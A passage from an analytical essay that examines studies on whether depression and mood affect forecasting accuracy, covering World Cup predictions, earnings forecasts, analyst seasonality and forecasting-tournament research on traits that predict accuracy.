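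The fans estimated how far randomly chosen teams would get, so most had little reason to care about the answer. People's hopes can distort their forecasts. In another study reported by RealClearMarkets, American football fans were far more likely to predict wins for teams they liked, and they kept doing so through a whole season despite financial incentives and weekly results. In the study of randomly chosen teams, there was less wishful thinking for depression to remove.

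The more depressed fans were less accurate in both waves of forecasts and on several measures. Jain and colleagues attribute this mainly to neglect of base rates. Of the 32 teams in the World Cup, 16 survive the group stage, eight reach the quarter-finals and one wins, which gives simple base rates of 50%, 25% and 3.1%. The depressed fans strayed further from the base rates than others did, especially when these were low. For example, they overestimated North Korea's chance of winning the tournament.

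The depressed fans' probabilities implied that 2.5 teams would win. They averaged 7.8% per team, when the average should have been 3.1%. People often give probabilities that add up to more than 100% when they judge many possibilities one at a time, so the other fans may have done this too, to a lesser degree.

The overestimates needn't reflect either hope or gloom. A probability near zero has far more room to rise than to fall, so careless answers will usually be too high. Suppose a forecaster gives the base rate nine times out of ten but loses concentration the tenth time and picks a random number between 0 and 100. The average is then

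0.9 × 3.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.8%

which also implies 2.5 winners. The table compares this person with two steadier forecasters, assuming for simplicity that nobody knows anything about the teams.

| Forecaster | Average probability | Implied winners | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always says 3.1% | 3.1% | 1 | 0.030 |
| Always says 7.8% | 7.8% | 2.5 | 0.032 |
| Says 3.1%, but one answer in ten is random | 7.8% | 2.5 | 0.061 |

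The steady overestimate barely affects the score, while the occasional random answer doubles it. Poor concentration is a common symptom of depression and could plausibly cause some of the errors, although this is speculation. Such errors would also be harder to correct than a constant bias, which someone else could subtract.

Another limitation is that the study covered only one tournament. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) works out how much luck affects such comparisons. If two people's forecasts typically differ by δ (the root-mean-square difference), the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores is at most

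δ / √N

where N is the number of questions. With 100 questions and a typical difference of 0.1, this is 0.01, so a gap of less than about 0.02 could easily be luck. The same paper describes a contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup. The top 15 to 20 forecasters finished within 0.1 of each other, and about half of them did worse than someone who always gave a win, a draw and a loss equal chances.

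Recruiting more fans doesn't remove this kind of luck, because they all forecast the same matches. Spain, one of the favourites, won in 2010. If an outsider had won, people who gave outsiders a high chance would have scored better. But probabilities that add up to 2.5 winners are wrong whatever the result, because exactly one team wins.

### Company profits and the national depression rate

In *The Up Side of Being Down*, Jannati, Khalaf and Nguyen studied forecasts on Estimize, a website where finance professionals, students and others predict companies' quarterly earnings per share. They analysed 45,627 forecasts by 1,754 users for 1,364 firms, from late 2011 to the end of 2016. The average forecast was wrong by 9 cents per share.

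Because the researchers did not know which users were depressed, they used Gallup polls that asked Americans whether a doctor or nurse had ever told them they had depression. On average 17.3% said yes, and this share varied little between quarters, with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. The researchers then tested whether forecast errors were smaller after quarters in which the share was higher.

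They were slightly more accurate. A one-standard-deviation rise in depression was associated with errors about 0.25 cents smaller, or 3% of the average error. After adjusting for fixed differences between users, firms, years and seasons, the difference was 0.20 cents. Jannati and colleagues compare this to the benefit of five more quarters' experience with a firm. That comparison overstates the benefit, because the effect of such experience in the same analysis was not significantly different from zero.

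The association remained when the researchers controlled for recessions, economic uncertainty, and survey measures of stress and worry, and when they removed the trend in the depression rate. Professional analysts in another database showed a similar pattern. A check based on Google searches is less convincing because the researchers chose words partly for how well searches for them rose and fell with the Gallup figure, and their list of seven includes "confident", "relaxation" and "figure".

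The main statistical problem is that everyone forecasting in a given quarter has the same value for national depression, so the 45,627 forecasts include only 21 different values of it. Adjusting for years and seasons leaves roughly a dozen independent values, and adding the full set of economic controls leaves about six. If profits happened to be easier to predict in a few of those quarters, that could produce these results. Jannati and colleagues found that the association remained significant when they allowed for errors shared within a period, but such corrections work poorly with so few periods.

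### Antidepressants as an instrument

Some third factor might affect both depression and forecast errors, so the researchers used an instrumental variable, which predicts depression but can affect forecasts only through depression. They first predicted the depression rate from the instrument, then tested whether forecast errors were smaller when the *predicted* rate was higher. If the instrument is valid, this excludes changes in depression that come from other causes of forecast errors.

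The instrumental variable was the average dose of common antidepressants prescribed across the country, accumulated over time, and it did predict the depression rate. With this instrument, a one-standard-deviation rise in depression was associated with forecast errors 1.34 cents smaller, nearly seven times the reduction estimated without it.

It is less clear that prescriptions affect forecasts only through depression. Jannati and colleagues argue that some doctors prescribe more readily than others for reasons unrelated to their patients. That could justify comparing patients of different doctors, but differences between doctors largely cancel out in a national average. The average still changes over time, but those changes could reflect new drugs, public campaigns or the expansion of health insurance in 2014. Antidepressants may also improve people's mood and concentration, and so affect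 their forecasts directly.

The researchers suggest that the instrumental estimate is larger because it removes bias from measurement error and omitted factors. It could equally be larger because the instrument is correlated with something else that changed in those years.

### Was there any optimism to remove?

Jannati and colleagues think depression improves forecasts mainly by reducing optimism. They analyzed forecasts that turned out too low separately from the rest. In most versions of the analysis, higher national depression went with smaller errors in forecasts that were too high or exactly right. It had no consistent relation to errors in forecasts that were too low.

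However, 57% of the forecasts were too low, and combining the two groups' average errors gives an underestimate of about 2 cents. If a gloomier mood had lowered every forecast by one cent, more than half would have become less accurate, and the average absolute error would have risen by at least 0.14 cents. The forecasts that were already too low should also have moved further from actual earnings, but they did not.

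The result for the high forecasts is also fragile. In one version of the analysis, it was statistically significant in the opposite direction. With the antidepressant instrument, it was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between firms. A forecast can also turn out too high without being optimistic. If a factory burns down, even a cautious forecast of the owner's profits will be too high.

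Their other explanation is that depressed people think more slowly and carefully. The researchers classed users as slow if they tended to forecast later than others who followed the same firms. The link between national depression and accuracy was stronger among these users in most versions of the analysis, though not significantly so in the strictest one. The difference was clearer for forecasts made in the last ten days before the results. But lateness is a crude measure of careful thought, since people may also forecast late because they started late or were waiting for news.

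### From the population to the forecaster

*When Mood Meets Markets* (2025), a University of Texas at Arlington press release, quotes Jannati as saying that mildly depressed people are less overly optimistic and process information more carefully. The study can't show this, because it compared quarters rather than people. Inferring what individuals are like from population averages is called the ecological fallacy. The invented figures below show how that inference could go wrong here.

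| Quarter | Share depressed | Error, depressed users | Error, other users | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 17% | 10.0 cents | 9.0 cents | 9.17 cents |
| Second | 18% | 9.7 cents | 8.7 cents | 8.88 cents |

The average error falls by about 3% as depression rises, but the depressed users are less accurate in both quarters. The average falls because profits became easier for everyone to predict.

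The size of the real effect makes the individual explanation look worse. If the users resembled the country, a rise of 0.45 percentage points would mean about eight more depressed people among the 1,754. For them alone to reduce the average error by 0.25 cents, each would have to improve by

0.25 / 0.0045 ≈ 56 cents

This is impossible when the average error is only 9 cents. Even if every newly depressed user became perfectly accurate, the share of users who are depressed would have to rise by almost three percentage points, six times the national increase.

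Perhaps the diagnosis rate tracks a broader change in mood that also affects people who have never had a diagnosis. That would be consistent with a link between mood and accuracy, but would not be evidence that depressed people forecast better than others. Or the depression rate may have coincidentally moved with something else that affected forecasts.

To get closer to the individual users, Jannati and colleagues used depression rates for each user's state, and the estimated effect was larger, at 2.3 cents per standard deviation. But when they compared states with high and low depression, the difference was clearly significant on only one of four measures, the one based on Google searches. They also looked at white, college-educated men with higher incomes, the group they assumed most users belonged to. Higher depression in that group was still associated with smaller errors, but by only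 0.11 cents. These checks are useful, but none of them measured depression in the forecasters themselves.

The distinction between mild and severe depression is also doubtful. The researchers describe the Gallup question as a measure of non-severe depression, but someone who had spent months in hospital with severe depression would also answer yes, as would someone who recovered ten years ago. They used three other measures to check for an effect of severe depression. The share of people who had little interest or pleasure in doing things nearly every day had no significant relation to forecast errors, and neither did a measure of chronic depression. Diagnoses of major depression in a medical survey were associated with errors 0.20 to 0.34 cents larger. The researchers report no significant effect of severe depression, but that is true only of the first two measures. Mild depression might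 improve forecasting while severe depression harms it, but these data can't show whether this is true of individuals.

### Professional analysts in autumn

Other researchers have used the seasons as a stand-in for mood. People with seasonal affective disorder become depressed in autumn and winter, when there is less daylight. Dolvin, Pyles and Wu (2009), in *Analysts Get SAD Too*, found that stock analysts generally overestimated earnings, but less so in those months. The change was clearest among analysts in northern states, where winter days are shorter. Unlike Estimize users, these analysts had an optimistic bias to reduce.

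*The Impact of Seasonal Affective Disorder on Financial Analysts* (Lo and Wu, 2018) also found that analysts were more pessimistic in autumn. The pessimism tended to recur in the same analysts, which suggests that some people are more susceptible than others and that the business calendar isn't the only cause. In UBC's *the stock market gets sad in winter too* (2017), Lo said that analysts also became less willing to make forecasts far more optimistic than their colleagues'.

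But the autumn forecasts were also less precise. Jannati and colleagues cite both studies as showing that seasonal gloom makes forecasts more accurate, which is hard to square with this. Less bias can easily come with more scatter, and the scatter may matter more. The average squared error combines them:

average squared error = bias² + scatter²

Suppose an analyst's summer forecasts are 3 cents too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4 cents around that average. Their average squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. If the autumn forecasts are only 1 cent too high on average but have a standard deviation of 6 cents, they are less biased but also less accurate, with an average squared error of 1 + 36 = 37.

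Daylight is only a rough proxy for an individual analyst's mood, so these studies share the Gallup figures' problem, though to a lesser degree. But they track the forecasters' own behaviour through the year, and accounting deadlines don't easily explain the difference between north and south.

### Mixed feelings about England

Hostler and Berrios (2020), in *The impact of mixed emotions on judgements*, followed 80 people during the 2018 football World Cup. Before and after each England game, participants reported how much they felt positive and negative emotions together, such as happiness mixed with sadness. They also predicted the score of each game. The preregistered study produced 480 observations.

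People whose feelings were more mixed at the end of one match predicted more probable scores for the next. This held after the researchers controlled for other emotions, attitudes and social background. The predictions can't have caused the feelings, which came first, but something else might have caused both. For example, a fan who follows the game closely might have more complicated feelings about a narrow win and also know which scores are common.

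The study measured how likely the predicted score was, not whether it was right. In football, 2–1 is a more likely score than 6–4, so someone who always predicted 2–1 would do well on this measure even if they couldn't tell one match from another. The result is nearly the opposite of the one in Jain and colleagues' study, where depressed fans strayed too far from what usually happens. The two results don't contradict each other, because mixed feelings aren't the same as depression, and a person who feels only sad doesn't have mixed feelings.

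### Could one account explain both results?

Depression may have two separate effects, which would explain the conflicting results. It may lower expectations, which would make forecasts more accurate when most people expect too much. It may also make people neglect base rates, which would make their forecasts of rare events less accurate. The World Cup study would mostly show the second effect, since it involved many unlikely outcomes and teams that few people cared about, while the earnings studies would mostly show the first.

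The evidence for this hypothesis is uneven. The World Cup results fit it well. So does the fall in analysts' optimism in autumn, although their loss of precision suggests that low mood has drawbacks even when there is a bias to correct. Estimize should be the best example of the first effect, but it fits badly because its users' forecasts were already too low on average. The two main results may not conflict, because Jain and colleagues measured depression in the forecasters themselves, while Jannati and colleagues measured it in the country where the forecasters lived. The World Cup study is the more direct evidence on whether depressed people forecast public events better, and it found that they did not.

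If the hypothesis is right, depressed people would forecast rare disasters especially badly. Suppose low mood shifts a forecast five points towards the worse outcome, and neglect of base rates adds ten points to the forecast for any rare event. For a pleasant event with a 3% chance, such as a small company's product succeeding worldwide, the errors partly cancel and the forecast is 8%. For a bank failure with the same chance, the errors add up and the forecast is 18%. The depressed people in Hobbs and colleagues' study who overestimated bad events in their own lives showed a similar pattern, but nobody has tested this on public events.

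A proper test would measure each forecaster's depressive symptoms and give everyone the same questions over several years, rather than in one tournament. The questions would cover good and bad events, some common and some rare. If the hypothesis is right, people with more symptoms will do better on common events that others are too hopeful about, and worst on rare bad ones. If they did worse on every kind of question, poor concentration would be a simpler explanation.

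## Which traits predict accuracy in forecasting tournaments?

Forecasting tournaments come close to providing such a test. Hundreds of people forecast the same public events for months or years, the organisers score every forecast, and participants often take psychological tests before they start. Researchers have used the results to show that accuracy correlates with intelligence, knowledge and some working habits. They have learned much less about depression because they have rarely asked participants about it.

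### How tournaments score people

Organisers publish questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012, each with a deadline and a clear rule for deciding the answer. Participants give probabilities and can change them until the question closes. The tournaments described here mostly use the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which a 75% forecast for an event that happens scores 2 × 0.25² = 0.125.

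Each forecast usually stands until the forecaster replaces it, and the organisers average the daily scores. Suppose a question is open for 60 days and a forecaster says 60% for the first 30 and 90% for the rest. If the event happens, the daily score is 0.32 at first and 0.02 later, which averages 0.17. A forecaster who stayed at 60% throughout would have averaged 0.32.

People also choose which questions to answer, so a good average may only mean that they chose easy ones. Researchers correct for this by standardising scores within each question:

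standardised score = (person's score − average score) / standard deviation of scores

Suppose forecasters' scores, where lower is better, average 0.50 on a hard question (standard deviation 0.20) and 0.10 on an easy one (standard deviation 0.05). A person who scores 0.40 on the hard question and 0.15 on the easy one gets standardised scores of −0.5 and +1. This person did better than average on the hard question and worse than average on the easy one, even though their raw score was worse on the hard question.

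Standardised scores measure how well someone forecasts relative to other participants, so they can't show whether the participants as a group are too hopeful. They also don't distinguish an optimist's errors from a pessimist's.

### Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a tournament between five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, did better than the other four. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed the first two years, using 743 people who had taken part in both and made at least 30 forecasts. Together they made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions.

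The forecasters' average score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every possible answer an equal chance. Differences between forecasters were fairly stable. The researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the remaining 174, a gap that should have vanished if accuracy were mostly luck.

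Before the tournament, participants spent about two hours on tests. The table shows how some of the test results and two measures of how people worked correlated with accuracy. It reverses the original signs, so positive numbers mean better forecasts.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Spatial pattern puzzles (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer (Cognitive Reflection Test) | 0.15 |
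| Numeracy | 0.09 |
| Political knowledge, two tests | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Need for closure (discomfort with leaving a matter unsettled) | −0.03 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

Actively open-minded thinking means being willing to look for evidence against one's beliefs and to revise them. The researchers measured it by asking people how much they agreed with statements about good thinking, so the score partly reflects how people like to see themselves.

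The best single test accounts for only about 5% of the variance in accuracy (the square of its correlation). Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together account for just under 10%. Intelligence also seemed to matter less as the tournament went on. The correlation between pattern-puzzle scores and accuracy was 0.22 for the first 50 questions and 0.10 for the last 50, perhaps because practice helped lower scorers catch up.

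Frequent revision had the strongest link with accuracy, but part of this link comes from the scoring. Events become easier to predict as the deadline approaches, and only people who return to a question benefit. When Mellers and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the link disappeared. Frequent revision is therefore useful in a tournament, but it doesn't show that someone makes better initial forecasts.

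People whom the researchers randomly assigned to teams or to training in probability were also more accurate. A model that combined tests, these working conditions and habits accounted for about 41% of the variance in accuracy.

### Traits and track records

IARPA ran a second competition in 2018 and 2019. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) uses it to compare how well tests predict a new forecaster's accuracy with how well a track record predicts it later. The first-season sample was 326 volunteers who had each made at least five forecasts, on a total of 188 questions. They had already spent an average of 51 minutes on tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, and had said how sure they were of their answers to the knowledge test.

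These measures, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters. The researchers then added each person's record on the first 10 questions to be resolved, then the first 20, and so on up to 80, and predicted accuracy on the remaining 108. Once 20 questions had been resolved, the record predicted accuracy better than everything else combined. With 80 resolved, the best model explained 57% of the variance.

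That figure depends on how accuracy is measured. With a simple average of standardised scores, the model explained 34%. Adjusting better for question difficulty and forecast timing raised this to 41%. The 57% came from item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives more weight to questions that separate strong from weak performers. A forecasting question with an obvious answer, like an exam question that everyone gets right, is little help in identifying who is skilled.

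Diligence also predicted accuracy. Until about 40 questions had been resolved, the most useful part of a person's record was the number of forecasts they had made.

In the second season, the researchers paid workers from Mechanical Turk to make at least five forecasts a week.

| | First season | Second season |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers | 547 paid workers |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
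| Explained by tests and demographics | 14% | 11% |
| Best model, with a record on 80 questions | 57% | 35% |
| Best model, with a record on 200 questions | – | 53% |

In this very different group, past performance was again the strongest predictor after 20 questions, although the model needed more questions to reach a similar level. Education and open-mindedness, two of the weaker predictors, no longer predicted accuracy. For education, this was probably because only 11% of the workers had a degree. For open-mindedness, people's answers to the items were so inconsistent with one another that the scale can hardly have measured anything.

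Of these measures, confidence is the most closely related to depressive realism. On average, the volunteers overestimated their quiz scores by 2 percentage points and the paid workers by 15. In both groups, more overconfident people forecast slightly worse, with correlations of about 0.15. If low mood improves forecasting by making people less sure of themselves, these correlations suggest the gain would be small. But the evidence is indirect, because being overconfident about a quiz isn't the same as being overconfident about the future.

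### Ranking the predictors

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) collected 89 correlations from 16 works, then compared many of the measures in a single dataset of 515 Good Judgment Project members who had worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves. For measures derived from the forecasts themselves, they calculated the measure on one half and used it to predict accuracy on the other.

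| Measure | Size of correlation | More accurate forecasters... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past accuracy | 0.74 | had better scores on other questions |
| Distance from the crowd's forecast | 0.60 | stayed closer to it |
| Size of revisions | 0.45 | made smaller ones |
| Frequency of revisions | 0.32 | revised more often |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.27 | scored higher |
| Confidence of first forecasts | 0.15 | gave more extreme probabilities |
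| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | rated themselves lower |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | rated themselves higher |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 | knew slightly more |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 | were no more likely to have one |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | did not rate themselves differently |

Conscientiousness is the only personality trait in the comparison, which omits the other four "Big Five" traits, including neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable). Atanasov and Himmelstein included conscientiousness because it predicts performance in most jobs, but people who called themselves conscientious forecast slightly worse. Only 311 people answered these items and the researchers tested many measures, so the result could be due to chance. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a trait that helps employees in general also helps forecasters.

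The researchers also separated calibration from resolution, which they call discrimination. Forecasters' resolution on one half of their questions predicted overall accuracy on the other half better than their calibration did (0.57 against 0.36). Most participants were already fairly well calibrated, and the best differed mainly in giving high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't. This weakens the case for recruiting gloomy forecasters, since lower expectations don't improve resolution.

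Forecasters whose first estimates were more confident, meaning further from even odds, also tended to be more accurate, because they had better resolution and were hardly any worse calibrated. A person whose low mood made every forecast less confident would probably have been less accurate in this tournament.

The crowd measure is the squared distance between a person's forecast and everyone's combined forecast. It is useful because organisers can calculate it before anyone knows the outcomes. Crowds are usually more accurate than most of their members, so people whose forecasts are close to the crowd's tend to be accurate too. But suppose the crowd gives an epidemic a 10% chance, the true chance is 20%, and one pessimistic forecaster says 20%. That forecaster is right but gets a worse crowd score than a colleague who says 10%. Selecting forecasters this way could exclude the people who would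 correct the crowd's optimism.

Forecasters' written explanations can also help predict their accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that Karvetski and colleagues (2021) used software to analyse explanations in two datasets. Forecasters who compared the event with similar past cases were more accurate (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32), as were those who weighed opposing considerations (0.20 and 0.28). Those who wrote more about the future were less accurate. These correlations are about as large as those for intelligence tests, and an organisation can collect explanations without waiting for outcomes.

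Zong and colleagues (2020) analysed the emotional tone of forecasters' explanations and found that strong sentiment, whether positive or negative, tended to go with lower accuracy. This is one of the few results from a forecasting platform that concern emotion, and it gives no reason to prefer optimists or pessimists. However, tone is a poor guide to mood, because an explanation about a famine will sound negative whatever the writer's mood.

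### An hour-long test

Building a track record takes months, so researchers led by Mark Himmelstein at the Forecasting Research Institute developed an alternative that takes about an hour. As they describe in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it combines cognitive tasks with a few real forecasting questions.

Some tasks measure how well people recognise and continue a pattern, much as a forecaster extends a trend. Others test reasoning with probabilities, including one that tests for denominator neglect, where people treat a 9-in-100 chance as larger than a 1-in-10 chance because 9 is larger than 1.

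In another task, people revise a probability after new information, which they should do according to Bayes' rule. Suppose that one machine in ten is faulty, and that an alarm goes off for 80% of faulty machines and 20% of working ones. Of 100 machines, the alarm will go off for 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 18 of the 90 working ones. The chance that a machine is faulty if the alarm goes off is therefore 8/26, or about 31%. Someone who answers 80% has ignored how rare faulty machines are.

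In another task, people must apply a decision rule correctly, for instance by choosing the cheapest product that meets a set of requirements. The forecasting questions concern real events that take a month or more to resolve, so the full score isn't available until then. The researchers compare the answers with normalised forecasts from earlier participants, so a single applicant can take the test without joining a tournament.

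An earlier version of the test explained more than 60% of the variance in accuracy elsewhere, and the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%. The latest version explains 75%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. That is higher than the 0.74 correlation between the two halves of forecasters' own records in Atanasov and Himmelstein's data. The figures aren't directly comparable, because how much variance a test can explain depends on how precisely researchers measure accuracy. Even so, the test clearly does better than the older batteries.

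Base-rate sensitivity and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. Jain and colleagues attributed the depressed fans' poor World Cup forecasts to neglect of base rates. If they are right, an employer can test for this neglect directly, without asking about anyone's mood.

The test is less good at finding the very best forecasters. About two-thirds of superforecasters, whom the Good Judgment Project picked from the top 2% of its participants each year, scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who interviewed only the top quarter would miss about a third of them. The earlier version of the test also separated weak forecasters from average ones better than it separated good from excellent ones.

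### Did anyone measure mood?

None of the large tournaments described above reports a result for depression, mood, optimism or neuroticism.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Depression, mood, optimism or neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mellers and colleagues | Intelligence, political knowledge, thinking style | Not in the battery |
| Himmelstein and colleagues, both seasons | Intelligence, political knowledge, confidence, thinking style | Not in the battery |
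| Atanasov and Himmelstein | Similar measures, plus conscientiousness | No result |
| *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* | Cognitive tasks and real forecasts | Not among the tasks |
| Jain and colleagues' World Cup study | Depressive symptoms | More depressed fans were less accurate |

The review *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* names frequent small revisions, fine-grained probabilities, logical consistency and skill at predicting other people's judgments as some of the best signs of a good forecaster. It also recommends further work on abilities, thinking styles, teams, training, expertise and engagement, but it doesn't include mood in either list.

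In the broadest study of personality, a different team gave a national sample of 927 people many questionnaires about personality, thinking style and motivation. The participants then answered 129 geopolitical questions over a year. The researchers reduced the questionnaires to four broad dimensions, which predicted accuracy no better than aptitude tests such as the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The dimensions affected accuracy mainly by making people too confident or not confident enough.

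This shows a plausible way for mood to matter, since depressed people are often less confident. But four broad dimensions can't isolate the effect of low mood. The researchers did find that personality measures could compete with aptitude tests for picking accurate forecasters while limiting bias in their confidence. It would be worth checking whether adding a depression questionnaire improves that selection.

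The most direct source on optimism is *Predicting with Positivity* (Antonio, 2024), a master's project at the University of Pennsylvania supervised by Mellers. Antonio examined survey data from the Good Judgment Project, but Mellers told him that the surveys had no questions specifically about optimism or other traits that interest positive psychologists. The closest items were about open-minded thinking.

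Antonio nevertheless writes that cautiously optimistic superforecasters often did well, and that emotional resilience correlated with their success. Neither trait was measured, so these claims are interpretations of how superforecasters behave. He also describes superforecasters as highly conscientious, but the one measured correlation, in Atanasov and Himmelstein's comparison, weakly linked conscientiousness with lower accuracy. He lists "optimism" among their qualities too, but by this he means confidence in themselves and their decisions, which people can have while still expecting bad events such as a war.

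In surveys from the first three years, almost no superforecasters agreed strongly that people should disregard evidence against their beliefs, but in the fourth year 39% rated this statement 6 or 7 out of 7. Antonio suggests that they had come to trust their own experience more. But that year 94% also gave a 6 or 7 to the statement that people should take such evidence into account. At least 33% would have had to agree strongly with both statements, so a recording error seems more likely.

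The absence of results on mood is therefore not evidence that mood is irrelevant. If researchers had given 743 people a depression questionnaire and found a correlation near zero, they could have ruled out a large effect. A sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.10, as strong as the one for open-mindedness. Adding the 21 items of the Beck inventory to a two-hour battery would have taken little extra time.

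Yeung and colleagues found an average disadvantage for depressed people of 0.09 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.045 if the groups are of equal size. A study would need around 3,900 forecasters to detect an effect that small, and the effect would be of almost no use for choosing whom to hire.

Intelligence offers an indirect estimate. In Stanek and Ones (2023), *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, the average correlation between depression, treated as a personality trait, and general mental ability is −0.14, based on 21,439 people. The correlation between intelligence and accuracy in Mellers and colleagues' data was 0.22. If depression affected forecasting only through its link with measured intelligence, its correlation with accuracy would be

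−0.14 × 0.22 ≈ −0.03

This effect is close to zero. A larger one would have to come from something else, such as effort. Depressed people often lack energy, and a forecaster who rarely updates old forecasts will score worse as the news changes. Lower confidence could also raise or lower accuracy. Nobody has tested these possibilities in a tournament.

### Who enters and who stays

Adding a depression questionnaire to a tournament wouldn't settle whether depression predicts accuracy, because tournament participants are unusual. The Good Judgment Project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a degree. Of the participants in Mellers and colleagues' study, 83% were men and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. In the first season of the later competition, 1,939 people completed the tests, but only 559 made any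 forecasts and 326 made five or more.

Depression makes it harder to start and keep up activities, so depressed people are probably less likely to join a tournament and more likely to drop out. The remaining participants would then differ less in their symptoms than people in general, which would weaken any correlation between symptoms and accuracy. If the spread of symptoms in a tournament were half that in the population, a true correlation of 0.20 would shrink to about 0.10.

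Dropout could also make depression appear to improve accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose depression has no effect on accuracy, and half of volunteers, depressed or not, are keen. Keen volunteers average a Brier score of 0.25 and the rest average 0.35, where lower is better. If all the keen volunteers stay, along with half of the less keen volunteers without depression and none of the less keen depressed ones, the remaining depressed forecasters will average 0.25 and the others about 0.28.

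| Group | Keen share of those who stay | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depressed | 100% | 0.25 |
| Not depressed | 67% | 0.28 |

Dropout can make depressed forecasters look more accurate even if their mood doesn't improve their judgment. Researchers could detect this by measuring symptoms before the tournament and checking who left. The researchers in the 2018 competition kept the test results of the 1,380 people who never forecast, which would have allowed such a check, but the tests didn't cover mood. Paying people for regular sessions, as in 2019, should reduce the problem, because staying then depends less on keenness.

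Self-selection is a serious problem for a psychologist who wants to know how depression affects judgment. It matters less to an organisation that recruits from volunteers, which mainly needs to know which applicants will forecast well. For those applicants, a record on a few dozen resolved questions is already a better guide than any personality trait researchers have tested.

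## Can forecasts be calibrated whatever the forecaster's mood?

A forecaster's record on resolved questions shows how they tend to err, and an organisation can correct some of those errors without knowing their cause. It therefore needs forecasts that feelings don't bias, which are much easier to get than forecasters who have no feelings. An epidemiologist who is terrified of a new virus can still put the chance of an outbreak at 10%, because she knows that about one similar virus in ten has caused one. A colleague who feels nothing about the virus may say 40% because he never looked up how often similar viruses caused outbreaks.

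### Fear, anger and estimates of risk

In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to read a short account of a tragic death and then estimate how often various misfortunes occur. The story raised their estimates of many risks, including ones unrelated to it, and a happy story lowered them. The general rise suggests that the tragic story changed readers' estimates by changing their mood, because if they had only learned something from a story about, for example, a fire, their estimates for fires should have risen most.

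Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people gave optimistic ones, closer to those of happy people. Their explanation was that fearful people feel uncertain and not in control, whereas angry people feel sure of what is happening and able to act. If this is right, two equally unhappy analysts could make opposite errors about the same war.

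The original evidence was weaker than its fame suggests. Some results had p-values of 0.055 and 0.08, which counted as support only because the researchers used one-tailed tests. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of the four studies in a preregistered replication with 780 American online workers. They measured how fearful, angry, happy and hopeful people generally were, then asked how likely various future events were in their lives. The predicted pattern appeared for events overall, for positive events and for ambiguous ones, where it is unclear how much control a person has. It did not appear for negative events or for choices between safe and risky options.

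The failure for negative events matters most here because risk forecasters estimate those events. The sample was large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.12 with 95% power, so a strong relation is unlikely. The researchers also tested hope, which, like fear, involves uncertainty and a lack of control, but the results did not fit the theory's predictions. The title of the replication's peer-review record, *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024), sums up the outcome.

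Lu and colleagues did not replicate the fourth study, in which Lerner and Keltner induced emotions to test whether they cause the difference. The replication therefore shows only that temperament is correlated with people's answers. Both teams measured how optimistic people were without checking what later happened to them, so neither team can show whether fear or anger makes estimates more accurate.

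### Do people think desired outcomes are more likely?

Hope could also bias forecasts by leading people to overestimate the chance of outcomes they want. This is hard to test with sports fans, such as the American football fans mentioned earlier who kept backing teams they liked, because fans also read and think more about their own team, and that attention could produce the same error.

Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu looked for an effect of desire in 1995 and found none. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, tried again with football. They picked a team at random for each participant, so that the participant had no prior reason to prefer it, and promised money if it won its next game. People gave a team a higher chance of winning when they would be paid for its victory than for its opponent's.

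In a follow-up experiment, the researchers drew attention to one team without offering any money, and participants again rated that team's chances higher. The researchers concluded that drawing attention to an outcome may be enough to explain the earlier result, which looks like wishful thinking, and that wishful thinking "still remains elusive". The follow-up shows that a forecast can be biased towards an outcome the forecaster has no reason to want, although it doesn't rule out that desire also has an effect.

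Focusing on an outcome that everyone fears could also inflate its estimated probability. The question "How likely is a bank failure this year?" draws attention to a failure, which might raise a cheerful person's estimate as well as a gloomy one's. A better question format may help more than a different forecaster. The Good Judgment Project's website required people to give every possible outcome a probability, with a total of 100%. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, note that this reduces the inflation. It would also have prevented the depressed football fans in Jain and colleagues' study from giving teams chances of winning the World Cup that added up to 250%.

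### A constant bias

Suppose that low mood does make a forecaster more pessimistic, and always by the same amount. It can't add the same number of percentage points to every forecast, because adding 20 points to 90% gives an impossible 110%. Log-odds avoid this problem:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

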